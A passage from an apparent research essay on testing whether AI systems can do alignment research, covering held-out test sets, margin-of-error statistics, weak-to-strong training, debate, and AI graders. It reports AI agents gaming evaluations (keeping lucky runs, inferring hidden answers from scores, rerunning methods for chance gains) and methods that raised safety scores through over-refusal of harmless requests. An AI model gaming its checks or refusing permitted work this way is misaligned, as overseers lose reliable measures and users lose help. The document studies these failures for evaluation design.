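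Later facts can reach the model through wrongly dated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Levine and colleagues also found that modern transcription software inserts modern facts into old text. They created another route when they trained the model to hold a conversation, because they used Claude to judge its answers. After this training, the smaller version answered in listicles. The model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, part of a project on rediscovering physics, notes that the project's standard base model includes some data from after 1900.

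It is also hard to prove that no later information leaked into a model's training. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests recall of 2,344 historical events. If the model recalls an event after its cutoff, something leaked. Failure to recall later events is informative only if the model can recall earlier ones. Another common test checks whether the model assigns lower probability to descriptions of later events. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff in 1840, found a similar drop in probability in models without that cutoff, including one trained on a collection that contained the test text.

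There is little evidence so far that these models can make major rediscoveries. Levine and colleagues repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained up to 1911 could discover general relativity, but they don't answer it. They did test whether models trained on pre-1931 text could learn to write Python programs from a few examples. The models solved only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to an example, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign.

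Lack of text is part of the problem. The 1930 model was trained on 260 billion tokens, and Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far too weak to stand in for a current research assistant. More recent cutoffs avoid this problem, but the results are mixed. *MOOSE-Chem* (2024) reports that a system largely rediscovered the main ideas of many later chemistry papers, while *InquiTree* (2026) found that agents did worse on papers published after their cutoff.

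An evaluator could also leave the knowledge in the model and disguise the questions. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a model chose between two explanations in each of five scientific disputes, three real and two invented. It was right 87% of the time with the original names and 48% with the names changed, when guessing would give 50%. The drop looks like a loss of recall, but changing names may also remove useful clues. The model did well on the invented disputes, which it couldn't have remembered, until the names changed. The disguise may also have failed for one real dispute, since the model still chose Einstein over Lorentz every time after the names changed.

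### What makes a good substitute

A field that is easy to remove may still be a poor substitute if it gives feedback much faster than alignment research does. Rust has a clear boundary, but a programmer finds out within seconds whether a program compiles. An alignment researcher can run an experiment in a few days but may wait years to learn whether a training method still works on much stronger models. Quick feedback would let the supervisors in the test correct errors that would survive in the real project. The evaluator could hide some of the feedback or choose a field where feedback is slow.

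The substitute field should also require judgement similar to that of alignment researchers, who have to decide which questions matter and how far a result on a small model applies to a larger one. Completing a set of proofs tests neither skill. The fields with the most reliable answers often require the least judgement. String theory is a compromise. Evaluators can use its literature to determine whether a calculation is right, but less reliably to judge whether a line of research was worth pursuing, because no experiment has confirmed the theory.

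Older disputes can provide both. In medicine, large trials have sometimes overturned treatments that doctors had accepted on weaker evidence. An evaluator could give a team the early evidence, ask which treatments to trust, and use the later trials as held-out answers. The feedback is slow, and interpreting the early evidence takes judgement. But medical knowledge appears throughout ordinary text, so a developer would have to find and remove every later mention of the results. String theory would be easier to remove because most people never write about it.

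### Good suggestions and high ratings

The commenter under *Protocol evaluations* objected that even string theory may be too different from alignment, because alignment depends more than string theory does on the AI giving suggestions that deal with the hard parts of the problem, rather than ones that are highly rated.

A bad suggestion in string theory may lead to a contradiction that a careful newcomer can find. In alignment, an assistant might suggest that researchers keep training a model until it passes every honesty test. That training could succeed by every available measure and still teach the model to hide its dishonesty. A protocol that relies on people's ratings might therefore work in string theory and fail in alignment. Task sandwiching can measure how often highly rated suggestions are wrong in string theory, but the commenter worries that the rate would be higher in alignment.

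Roger's post suggests testing the protocol in many fields as a partial reply. If it works in all of them, it should work in alignment too, unless alignment differs in a way that changes how the AI and the protocol interact. Adding more fields doesn't help much by itself, because a protocol that fails in a third of all fields would still pass in five randomly chosen ones 13% of the time, and alignment isn't a randomly chosen field.

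It would be more useful to pick fields that differ in how easily a bad suggestion can earn a high rating. If the protocol does equally well in all of them, the objection is much weaker. If it does worse in fields where ratings are less trustworthy, the developer should expect it to do even worse on alignment.

But every extra field leaves another gap in the model. If the filter for each of five fields removed 8.4% of the training documents, as the stricter biology filter did, and the filters didn't overlap, the developer would lose 42% of the data. The model might no longer resemble the one the developer meant to test. More selective filters would reduce the loss. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier cut the share of removed documents from 9.4% to 5% in the last phase of training.

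## Collecting the test set in advance

Task sandwiching can take as long as the project it stands in for, but evaluators can avoid most of this wait by collecting a test set of questions and verified answers beforehand. The experts do their work once, and software can then score every new model, prompt or training method as soon as it is ready.

If experts earn $150 an hour and need half an hour to write and check each item, a 300-item test set costs $22,500. That is a lot to spend on testing one model, but if a developer scores 1,000 versions on the set, the expert labour comes to $22.50 per version.

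This speed is most useful for measuring generalisation, meaning how well what a model learned carries over to cases unlike its training data. Developers can't reliably predict which training method will generalise best, so they have to try many. Protocols with human supervisors benefit less, because people have to redo the items for every version, and anyone who has seen the answers can't supervise the same items again.

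### Building the set

An evaluator can build a stored test set in six steps:

1. Define the shift, which is the way the test cases will differ from the training cases. It should resemble the difference between the training and the real research.
2. Collect items that the current model gets partly right, so that scores can rise or fall.
3. Ask people who did not write the answers to verify them.
4. Check for contamination.
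5. Seal a final portion and use it only to score finished methods.
6. Set a date for replacing the items.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an Anthropic project that took many of these precautions. AI agents had to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small language models, and the researchers scored the results mostly on existing benchmarks (public test sets). They required each hidden test to involve the same cause of misbehaviour as the visible ones, but in different situations. A model that lies under pressure may need a different fix from one that lies because a user told it to, so a method that fixes only the first problem hasn't necessarily failed to generalise.

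Chen and colleagues also used a benchmark only if the original model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 out of 1, so that there was room to improve. They checked the answers by reading about 25 examples from each benchmark. That is enough to expose a badly faulty benchmark, but if 11% of the answers were wrong, a random sample of 25 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no errors.

An evaluator with access to the training data can check for contamination by searching the data for the test items and reworded copies. An evaluator without access can write new items by the same process as the old ones and compare models' scores on the two sets. The blog post *train test split* (2025) describes how the machine learning researcher Benjamin Recht did this with a widely used dataset and years of published models. The models scored lower on the new items but kept the same ranking. A general drop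 like this may only mean that the new items are harder. Contamination is a more likely explanation when one model's score drops much further than the others.

Information can also leak between two portions of the evaluator's own data. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, a post about classifying concert recordings, warns that software that appears to recognise a song may partly be recognising a particular night. All versions of one performance therefore belong in the same portion, as do all the questions an evaluator takes from one research paper. The post also warns that if an evaluator uses test results to choose how confident a model must be before its answer counts, those test items can no longer give an unbiased score.

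Chen and colleagues stored their hidden items under a separate user account that the agents couldn't read. But even a well-hidden set becomes less useful over time, because people learn what raises the score. The University of Oxford's *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* describes a public challenge in which entrants had an incentive to find loopholes in a safety metric and raise their scores without building safer tools. The organisers changed the metric for the following year. Setting a replacement date in advance also stops a developer from keeping an old set because its scores are flattering.

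### From easy problems to hard ones

Researchers with an unsolved question can usually find easier questions in the same field that somebody has solved, so an obvious shift to test is from easy problems to hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this shift on MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They trained models on solutions to levels 1–3 and tested them on 500 problems from all five levels.

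A 34-billion-parameter model solved 35.4% of the test problems at the first attempt when trained on every level, and 32.2% when trained only on the easier levels. Sun and colleagues also trained separate models on only the easier levels to judge solutions, and found that these judges could still pick out good solutions to harder problems. When the 34-billion-parameter model produced 256 solutions per problem and the researchers took the most common answer, it scored at most 46.0%. With a judge and 1,024 solutions, it scored 52.5%, although some of that gain may be due to the extra solutions.

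This is encouraging for supervision because it suggests people who can check only easy work could train a judge that helps with harder work. But mathematics is a favourable case, because a step in a hard proof often looks much like a step in an easy one. Judging whether a research project is worth pursuing may not break down into familiar steps.

Later work found that generalization was more limited. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten levels, using models' results to estimate difficulty. Training helped less the further apart the training and test levels were, whether the test questions were harder or easier than the training questions. Success on questions one level harder than the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model will succeed on much harder ones.

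Changing how a problem is represented can matter more than changing its difficulty. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), nearly every training method that used easy cases also improved results on harder ones. When the researchers represented the same procedure differently, the benefit was almost zero or negative. A test set for a research assistant should therefore vary both the representation and the difficulty of its problems.

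### What a model has learned to prefer

A model can pass a demanding test for the wrong reason. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) looked for such cases in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, using 69 shifts between training and test data. They studied reward models, here models that judge which of two answers better follows an instruction. Some shifts are simply large, such as training on Python programming and testing on American history. Others probe for a suspected mistake, for example by mentioning a $100 reward for disobeying the instruction.

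They wanted to separate bad generalisation from lack of ability, so they calculated

elicitation = S ÷ T,

where S is the model's accuracy on the new task after training on the original one, and T is the accuracy it can reach with training on the new task. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on Python scored 84% on history, with an elicitation of 87%. This implies that training on history would have taken it to about 97%.

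The model did much worse on the probing tests. It often preferred the disobedient answer when the instruction mentioned a reward, and it favoured answers that repeated common misconceptions. Clymer and colleagues compared it with a simple rule that always picks the answer the untrained model can predict more easily. The trained model agreed with this rule on 70% of the test examples but picked the right answer on only 66%. It had apparently learned to prefer something that usually accompanies good answers, but the researchers couldn't establish exactly what.

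The researchers collected 15 difficult shifts into a benchmark. The best training technique scored near or below chance on six of them. The scores are low partly because the researchers picked shifts on which standard training did badly. The models are also very old. But the same design could help test whether an alignment assistant gives good suggestions or just highly rated ones. An evaluator can include pairs in which the better suggestion is less conventional or less pleasing, so that a model that has only learned what people like will fail.

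The study also gives some support for testing on small models first. Across the 69 shifts, the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy correlated at 0.95 with the 13-billion-parameter model's and at 0.74 with the 3-billion-parameter model's. These models differ in size by at most a factor of ten, so the correlations provide little evidence about much larger jumps.

### Questions newer than the model

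Another way to avoid contamination is to use answers that nobody knew when the developer trained the model. Biologists do this in CAFA, a challenge to predict what proteins do. According to PROTEA's *CAFA Evaluation Protocol*, the organisers compare an older snapshot of a database, which entrants may use, with a newer one. The proteins that gained new experimental findings between the two become the test set. Findings without experimental support don't count, so a method can't score well merely by agreeing with other prediction software.

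An evaluator could test a research assistant in the same way by asking it to predict the results of experiments published after its training. However, a result may have appeared before its publication date in a preprint, a talk or a code repository. Developers may also update a model after its stated cutoff, and an assistant with web access can look the answer up. Even the question can hint at the answer, because researchers publish successes more readily than failures. A model that always answers "yes, the method helped" may therefore do well without understanding the experiments.

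New items, like the papers used in shadow evaluations, don't stay new, so the evaluator has to wait for more results to appear before testing later models. This makes testing slower than with a stored test set, and models are harder to compare if each one is tested on different questions.

### How many items are enough

Suppose two models each get about half their questions right, and the evaluator tests them on separate sets of n items. The 95% margin of error for the difference between their accuracies is

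1.96 × √(0.25/n + 0.25/n).

If two models are tested on 100 items each, the difference between their scores is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, so one could score 55% and the other 45% even if they were equally good. With 1,000 items each, the margin falls to about 4.4 points.

The margin is usually smaller if both models answer the same items, because an item that both get right, or both get wrong, has no effect on the difference. Let b be the number of items that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. The difference is (b − c) ÷ n, and its margin of error is roughly

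1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n.

With 100 items, b = 12 and c = 8, the first model leads by 4 points, with a margin of 8.7 points instead of 14. With 1,000 items and the same proportions, the lead is still 4 points but the margin falls to 2.8, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the first model is better. Two separate sets of 1,000 items would have left the result in doubt.

Testing both models on the same items helps more when their mistakes are similar. Two versions of one model often fail on the same items, which makes the comparison much more precise. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, one would be right and the other wrong on about half the items, and the margin would be as wide as with separate test sets. Sun and colleagues found a gap of 3.2 points between training on all levels and training on easy ones, which is smaller than the 5.9-point margin for two separate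 sets of 500 problems. Only the item-by-item results could show whether the gap is more than chance.

Both formulas assume the items are independent. A hundred questions about ten papers may contain much less information than a hundred questions about a hundred papers. So when a benchmark used templates to turn each scenario into many questions, Chen and colleagues counted only the scenarios.

Chen and colleagues' check for side effects shows that a small sample can miss moderate losses. They disqualified a method if it damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, using 200 or 300 items for each. A method failed only if its confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's, so it could lose roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. The instruction-following score fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and every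 one passed. The original and modified models answered the same items, so a paired comparison could have been stricter. If the two models disagreed on 20% of 200 items, the margin for that comparison would be about 6 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check can rule out a collapse but not a smaller loss.

Picking the highest of many scores also overstates the winner's accuracy. If 100 methods all have a true accuracy of 50% and their errors are independent, the best score on a 100-item test will average about 62.5%, but the winning method will score only about 50% on new items. A larger test set reduces this error, and with 1,000 items the best score would average about 54%. But AI agents can try new methods far faster than experts can write new items.

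### Agents with unlimited access to their score

Anthropic researchers ran into this problem in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find better ways for a small model to teach a larger one. The small model makes mistakes when it labels the training data, but a good method lets the larger model become more accurate than its teacher. The researchers measured the performance gap recovered, using the teacher's accuracy as the baseline and the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels as the reference.

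The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, so the two groups didn't do equal amounts of work.

The researchers hid the correct answers from the agents but let them submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned their test set into a validation set, which is used to choose between methods, not to measure the final one. Some agents kept the luckiest of many random runs or used changes in the score to work out hidden answers. Others found patterns in the data that predicted the answers without teaching from the small model. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated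 Alignment Researchers* (2026), one agent noticed that the most common answer to each maths problem was usually right and told the larger model to choose it.

None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts. They disqualified the cases they detected. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. The researchers also tested on problems from different maths competitions and on harder coding problems. An unfamiliar test set reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on it, and these shortcuts worked on the new problems too.

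Trying the methods on different tasks was more informative. The researchers applied two methods developed on chatbot replies to maths and coding, allowing only their settings to change. The better one recovered 0.94 of the gap in maths and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human result. The other recovered 0.75 in maths but made results worse in coding. It relied on the larger model's initial guesses, which were much weaker for code.

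The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. It raised the score by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap on chatbot replies. The trial is therefore little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. The researchers suspect the gain was small because they used a simple way of asking the model for its preferences. They also warn that the agents' ideas tend to depend on features of the models and data the agents started with.

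### Visible and hidden benchmarks

The August study, which shares two authors with the April one, made the score harder to exploit. The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and never saw the test questions. For each kind of misbehaviour, they had three to five visible benchmarks to improve on. The score on each benchmark was again the share of a gap that the method closed, this time the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. If a method makes no improvement on just one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

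Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Their best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for flattering agreement with users, and 96%, for exploiting flaws in a scoring rule. The researchers then used hidden benchmarks that differed from the visible ones in various ways:

| Misbehaviour | Gap closed on visible benchmarks | Hidden benchmark | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
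| Seeking power | 41% | Unseen games from one of the visible benchmarks | New scenarios |
| Making claims that a source doesn't support | 40% | Checking summaries for consistency | New dataset |
| Obeying instructions planted in a document | 79% | An agent that uses tools | New format |

For all ten problems, the method with the highest visible score also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then chose methods for further testing partly by their hidden scores, so these benchmarks could no longer serve as an untouched final test. They used Petri for the final test instead, a tool in which an AI auditor invents new situations and talks to the model over several turns. The chosen methods reduced misbehaviour in almost every comparison, as judged by another AI model.

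The improvements also held up when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is better evidence of transfer than the single attempt with Sonnet 4, but the largest of these models had only 14 billion parameters, which is much closer in size to the small models the agents had worked on than to a current frontier model.

The variety of visible benchmarks seems to have been essential. When one team of agents worked on planted instructions with a single benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on the two related benchmarks that the other team had used. The researchers repeated the experiment with three teams working on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but the winning methods had almost no average effect on the others.

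More optimisation also brought smaller benefits as scores rose. On deception, the original model had a Petri score of 7.5, where lower is safer. A mid-ranked method reduced this to 5.4, and the winning method to 5.7. On planted instructions, the original model scored 8.7, the mid-ranked method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods on each problem, so they don't claim a general rule. But an evaluator who looked only at the visible benchmarks would have expected the winners to do better.

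A method can also score well while introducing a new fault. In a separate week-long run, agents tried to improve a 32-billion-parameter model on ten problems at once, and Petri scored the results. The best valid method scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse more harmless requests. Every method that scored between these two failed the same check. Without that check, the developer would have chosen a less useful model that appeared much safer.

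Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, allowing up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven problems that the humans had chosen, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

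They also used AI monitors to look for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 produced a winning method, although a subtler agent might have escaped detection.

Finally, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's Petri alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This task is closer to the work that developers want an assistant to do, but Petri was no longer an independent test because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score.

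All these experiments concern failures that somebody already knew how to measure. The researchers chose each hidden benchmark because it involved the same fault as the visible ones. The results are good evidence that a fix can carry over to new examples of a known problem, but much weaker evidence about whether an assistant can find a problem that nobody has written a test for yet.

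## Using AI systems as supervisors and graders

A stored test set saves experts' time, but each time the developer changes the model, people still have to supervise it on every item. An AI system can do this supervision instead, and another can grade open-ended work that has no answer key. The AI supervisor replaces the uninformed human, so it should know too little to check the model's answers without help. The AI grader must be able to tell good work from bad, because it replaces the expert.

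Papers often call both AI supervisors and AI graders "judges", but their mistakes have different effects. A grader that accepts a false answer makes the score wrong, whereas the experiment may still be working as intended when a supervisor accepts one, because a human supervisor might have accepted it too.

To build an AI supervisor, the evaluator takes a model weaker than the one under test, or withholds information from an equally strong one, and confirms that it does badly on its own. Using an AI supervisor instead of people saves a lot of human labour. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) required about nine weeks and over a thousand hours of people's time to test a few supervision methods. An AI supervisor also retains no memory of the items between runs, so the evaluator can reuse them to test each new version of the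 protocol.

An AI grader is usually one of the strongest models available, working from a rubric and sometimes also the code and logs. Lee and colleagues used one that graded 135 papers in about 63 hours, or 28 minutes each. Kirgis and colleagues say that in-depth expert grading takes days, which is why they could study only two papers.

### Weak-to-strong training

The most fully automated form of sandwiching lets a small model's labels train a large one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI in three steps:

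1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples.
2. They trained a large model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

They scored the student by the performance gap recovered, with the small model as the baseline and the copy from step 3 as the reference.

A student that copied its teacher exactly would copy the mistakes too and recover nothing. Burns and colleagues hoped the labels would instead bring out knowledge the large model already had. For example, a model that can write complicated code can probably also tell, to some extent, whether the code does what the user asked.

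Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. When a teacher at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to make confident predictions. It did much worse at learning which chatbot replies people prefer, and no method worked consistently on every task. The researchers checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, but they held out GPT-4 and about half the language tasks until later.

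These models are now history, but the setup is still in use, and Anthropic's agents worked on the same problem in April 2026.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why such results may be too optimistic about human supervision. First, a large model may be unable to predict a small model's mistakes well, which makes them hard to imitate, but it has been trained on a great deal of human writing and could learn to predict what people will wrongly approve. Second, the training text contains many examples of people doing these tasks well, which makes good performance easier to bring out, but it has no such examples for research beyond what anyone has done.

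Weak-to-strong training also tests only whether a model can learn from flawed labels. A research team has to decide whether to believe a particular finding, and the small model is never used for that.

### Human and AI judges of the same debates

To find out whether AI supervisors predict what people would do, an evaluator can give both the same job. Khan and colleagues used questions from QuALITY, the story-reading test in the 2022 sandwiching experiment, but their supervisors never saw the story. In the debate condition, two copies of a model that had read the story argued for different answers over three rounds. Software marked which of their quotations really came from the text. In the comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. These are the results with the most persuasive models:

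| Help for the supervisor | Human supervisors | AI supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The AI supervisors ranked the three conditions correctly, and debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both people and AI supervisors. But the single adviser raised accuracy by 18 points for people and only 6 for AI supervisors. An evaluator who tested only AI supervisors would therefore have estimated debate's advantage over a single adviser at 22 points, when it was 10 for people. This is some evidence that AI supervisors can rank protocols, but their results predicted people's accuracy poorly.

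The result also depends on which model is the supervisor. GPT-4-Turbo was better at judging debates than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5. The AI supervisors were also strongly biased by the order of the speakers and the length of their arguments, so Khan and colleagues ran every debate twice with the order swapped and set strict word limits.

Testing what happens as models become more persuasive took far less time with AI supervisors than it would have with people. The supervisor became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. An adviser with no opponent can use its extra skill to defend a wrong answer.

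*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar contrast with claims about Covid and climate change. Two AI supervisors, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B, did better when a single adviser argued for the truth and far worse when the adviser argued against it. Their accuracy was steadier with debate, although GPT-4o's accuracy still depended on whether the correct side spoke first.

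The supervisors in the 2024 experiment lacked only the story, whereas a scientist checking an assistant may have all the data and still be unable to follow the reasoning. The debates also relied on verified quotations. Without them, a debater could have invented a different story to support its answer. In research, execution logs could sometimes serve the same purpose, but many disputes are about what the data mean.

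### Errors that supervisor and model share

An AI supervisor can be as accurate as a person and still be a bad substitute. For example, a model might answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, while a human supervisor and an AI supervisor would each get 60 right on their own. The person's errors are unrelated to the model's, so the person correctly answers 12 of the 20 questions that the model gets wrong. The AI supervisor was trained on similar text and makes many of the same mistakes as the model, so it correctly answers only 4 of those 20, along with 56 of the 80 that the model gets right. The person could therefore catch three times as many of the model's errors.

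There is good evidence that models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The overlap was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, after adjusting for the agreement that high accuracy alone produces. If this continues, models may gain less from training on each other's labels.

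Newer evidence suggests that taking the supervisor from a different company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten AI judges on which of two answers people prefer. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, and judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The 2025 finding about developers came from multiple-choice questions and a different measure, so both results could be right.

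A correlation of 0.21 sounds low, but it greatly reduces the value of a panel. If every pair of k judges has error correlation ρ, averaging their verdicts reduces random error by about as much as

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. For ten judges and ρ = 0.21, that is 10 ÷ 2.89, or about 3.5. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

Changing the type of system may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", which are cheaper and faster at marking work against a rubric. Both kinds tended to err in the same places, including each vendor's more expensive models. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort. The study couldn't determine why. The judges may have had similar training, or they may all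 have read the rubric too literally. In some cases, the human markers disagreed among themselves.

If an AI supervisor tends to make the same errors as the assistant, it will miss more of the assistant's mistakes than a comparable person would, making the protocol look worse than it is. An AI grader with the same tendency will mark those mistakes as correct, which makes the assistant look better than it is. Before relying on AI supervisors, an evaluator should therefore have people supervise a sample of the same items and compare how many wrong answers each group accepts, and which ones.

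### Checking a grader against experts

Lee and colleagues checked their AI grader, GPT-6 Astra, by giving scientists three AI-written follow-ups to their own papers, without names and in random order. They split the scientists' replies into separate criticisms. For each one they asked whether an item on the checklist covered it and, if so, whether the grader had reached the same verdict:

| What the scientists judged | Criticisms | Covered by the checklist | Grader agreed | Agreed, as a share of all |
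|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met the follow-up direction | 41 | 41 | 41 | 100% |
| Major weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 125 | 104 | 78% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 55 | 35 | 48% |

The grader reliably assessed what the checklist was designed to cover, but it missed about half of the points scientists raised about quality. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. The grader had given the same paper a high mark on this point, with high confidence, because the paper compared its method with many earlier ones.

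This check counts only faults that the scientists found. It can't show how often the grader objects to something a scientist would accept.

Lee and colleagues also tested the consistency of two graders by having each mark the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for only 57.7%, although Opus 5.5 was slightly more consistent on individual checklist items. A submission must pass every item to pass overall, so changing the verdict on one item changes the grade only if the submission passes all the others. Opus 5.5's changes were apparently more often on items that decided the grade. Evaluators should therefore test the consistency of final grades as well as individual items. Consistency does not establish accuracy, since a grader that failed every submission would be perfectly consistent.

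In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Its final reviews included many of the human experts' main objections, but mixed the most damaging faults with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents relied too much on its verdict.

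Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how accurate the AI reviewer was. The authors rejected both papers, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have agreed with them both times. To measure the reviewer's accuracy, an evaluator has to include papers that experts consider good. The original authors' own papers would be a natural choice, provided the AI reviewer hasn't seen them.

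### When the experts disagree

Comparing a grader with experts also requires experts who agree with each other. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied this with ten AI safety researchers who had six months to four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers scored every proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores.

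To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. Two researchers who had merely talked each other round therefore didn't count as agreeing:

| Judgements included | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Only those made with "strong" confidence | 59% | 68% |

The study's main result on agreement is a rise from 53% to 68%, where guessing would give about 50%. Discussion alone did not raise agreement. Agreement rose only where a researcher was strongly confident (65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion). On the others, it was 46% or lower, so much of the improvement came from leaving out the hard cases.

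Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 32% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, found the text confusing or didn't know about earlier work, all problems that discussion can fix. In another 44%, the researchers had different expectations about how well a technique would work, or weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and longer discussion may not resolve those disagreements.

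For the final test, the researchers kept 92 pairs of proposals where one person was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 pairs where someone else had scored both proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60% of the labels, and the other models did about as well as chance. The margin of error for each model is roughly ten percentage points either way.

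Changing the order of two proposals moved a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Without the question, they did 17 points better on pairs of proposals written for the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. Showing the models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some of them and hurt others. The models' explanations suggest they often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked.

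As in a sandwiching experiment, errors in the expert reference limit even a perfect score, and the rate of agreement gives an idea of how much. If two experts each make the better choice with probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

A = a² + (1 − a)², so a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) ÷ 2.

When two experts agree on 68% of labels (A), each expert is right 80% of the time (a). A perfect grader would therefore match one expert's labels only 80% of the time, and a grader as accurate as the experts would match them 68% of the time. If the experts agreed on only 53% of labels, a perfect grader would match one expert's labels 62% of the time.

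The same reasoning shows that imperfect labels don't explain Fable 5's low score. With 77% agreement, the labels would be right about 87% of the time, and a grader that matches 60% of them would be right about 64% of the time. Experts who make the same mistakes agree more often than the formula predicts, so their labels are less accurate than this estimate. Where experts disagree about what is valuable, there may be no correct answer.

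Using more experts helps if their errors are independent. If three experts are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. Filtering out close cases also makes the labels more reliable, but a grader that does well on clear cases may be useless on close ones, where a team most wants advice.

### Correcting a pass rate

An evaluator who knows how often a grader makes mistakes can correct its overall results without having experts read every paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. The formula uses the grader's sensitivity (the share of good papers it passes) and specificity (the share of bad papers it fails), both measured on a sample that experts and the grader have marked.

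Imagine that a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 40% of an assistant's papers. If θ is the share that are really good, the grader passes 0.9 of those and 0.2 of the rest, so

0.9θ + 0.2(1 − θ) = 0.40.

Solving for θ gives the general formula:

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.40 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 29%.

The correction removes more than a quarter of the apparent successes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction, assuming that the sample marked twice is independent of the papers being scored.

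The formula becomes unstable when the grader is poor, because the denominator, which statisticians call Youden's J, gets close to zero. In the example J is 0.7, so one extra point in the pass rate adds 1.4 points to the estimate. If J were 0.1, it would add ten. Errors in the two rates also distort the estimate, which would be 17% instead of 29% if the specificity were really 0.7. To measure a specificity of 0.8 to within ten points, the evaluator needs about 60 papers that experts consider bad.

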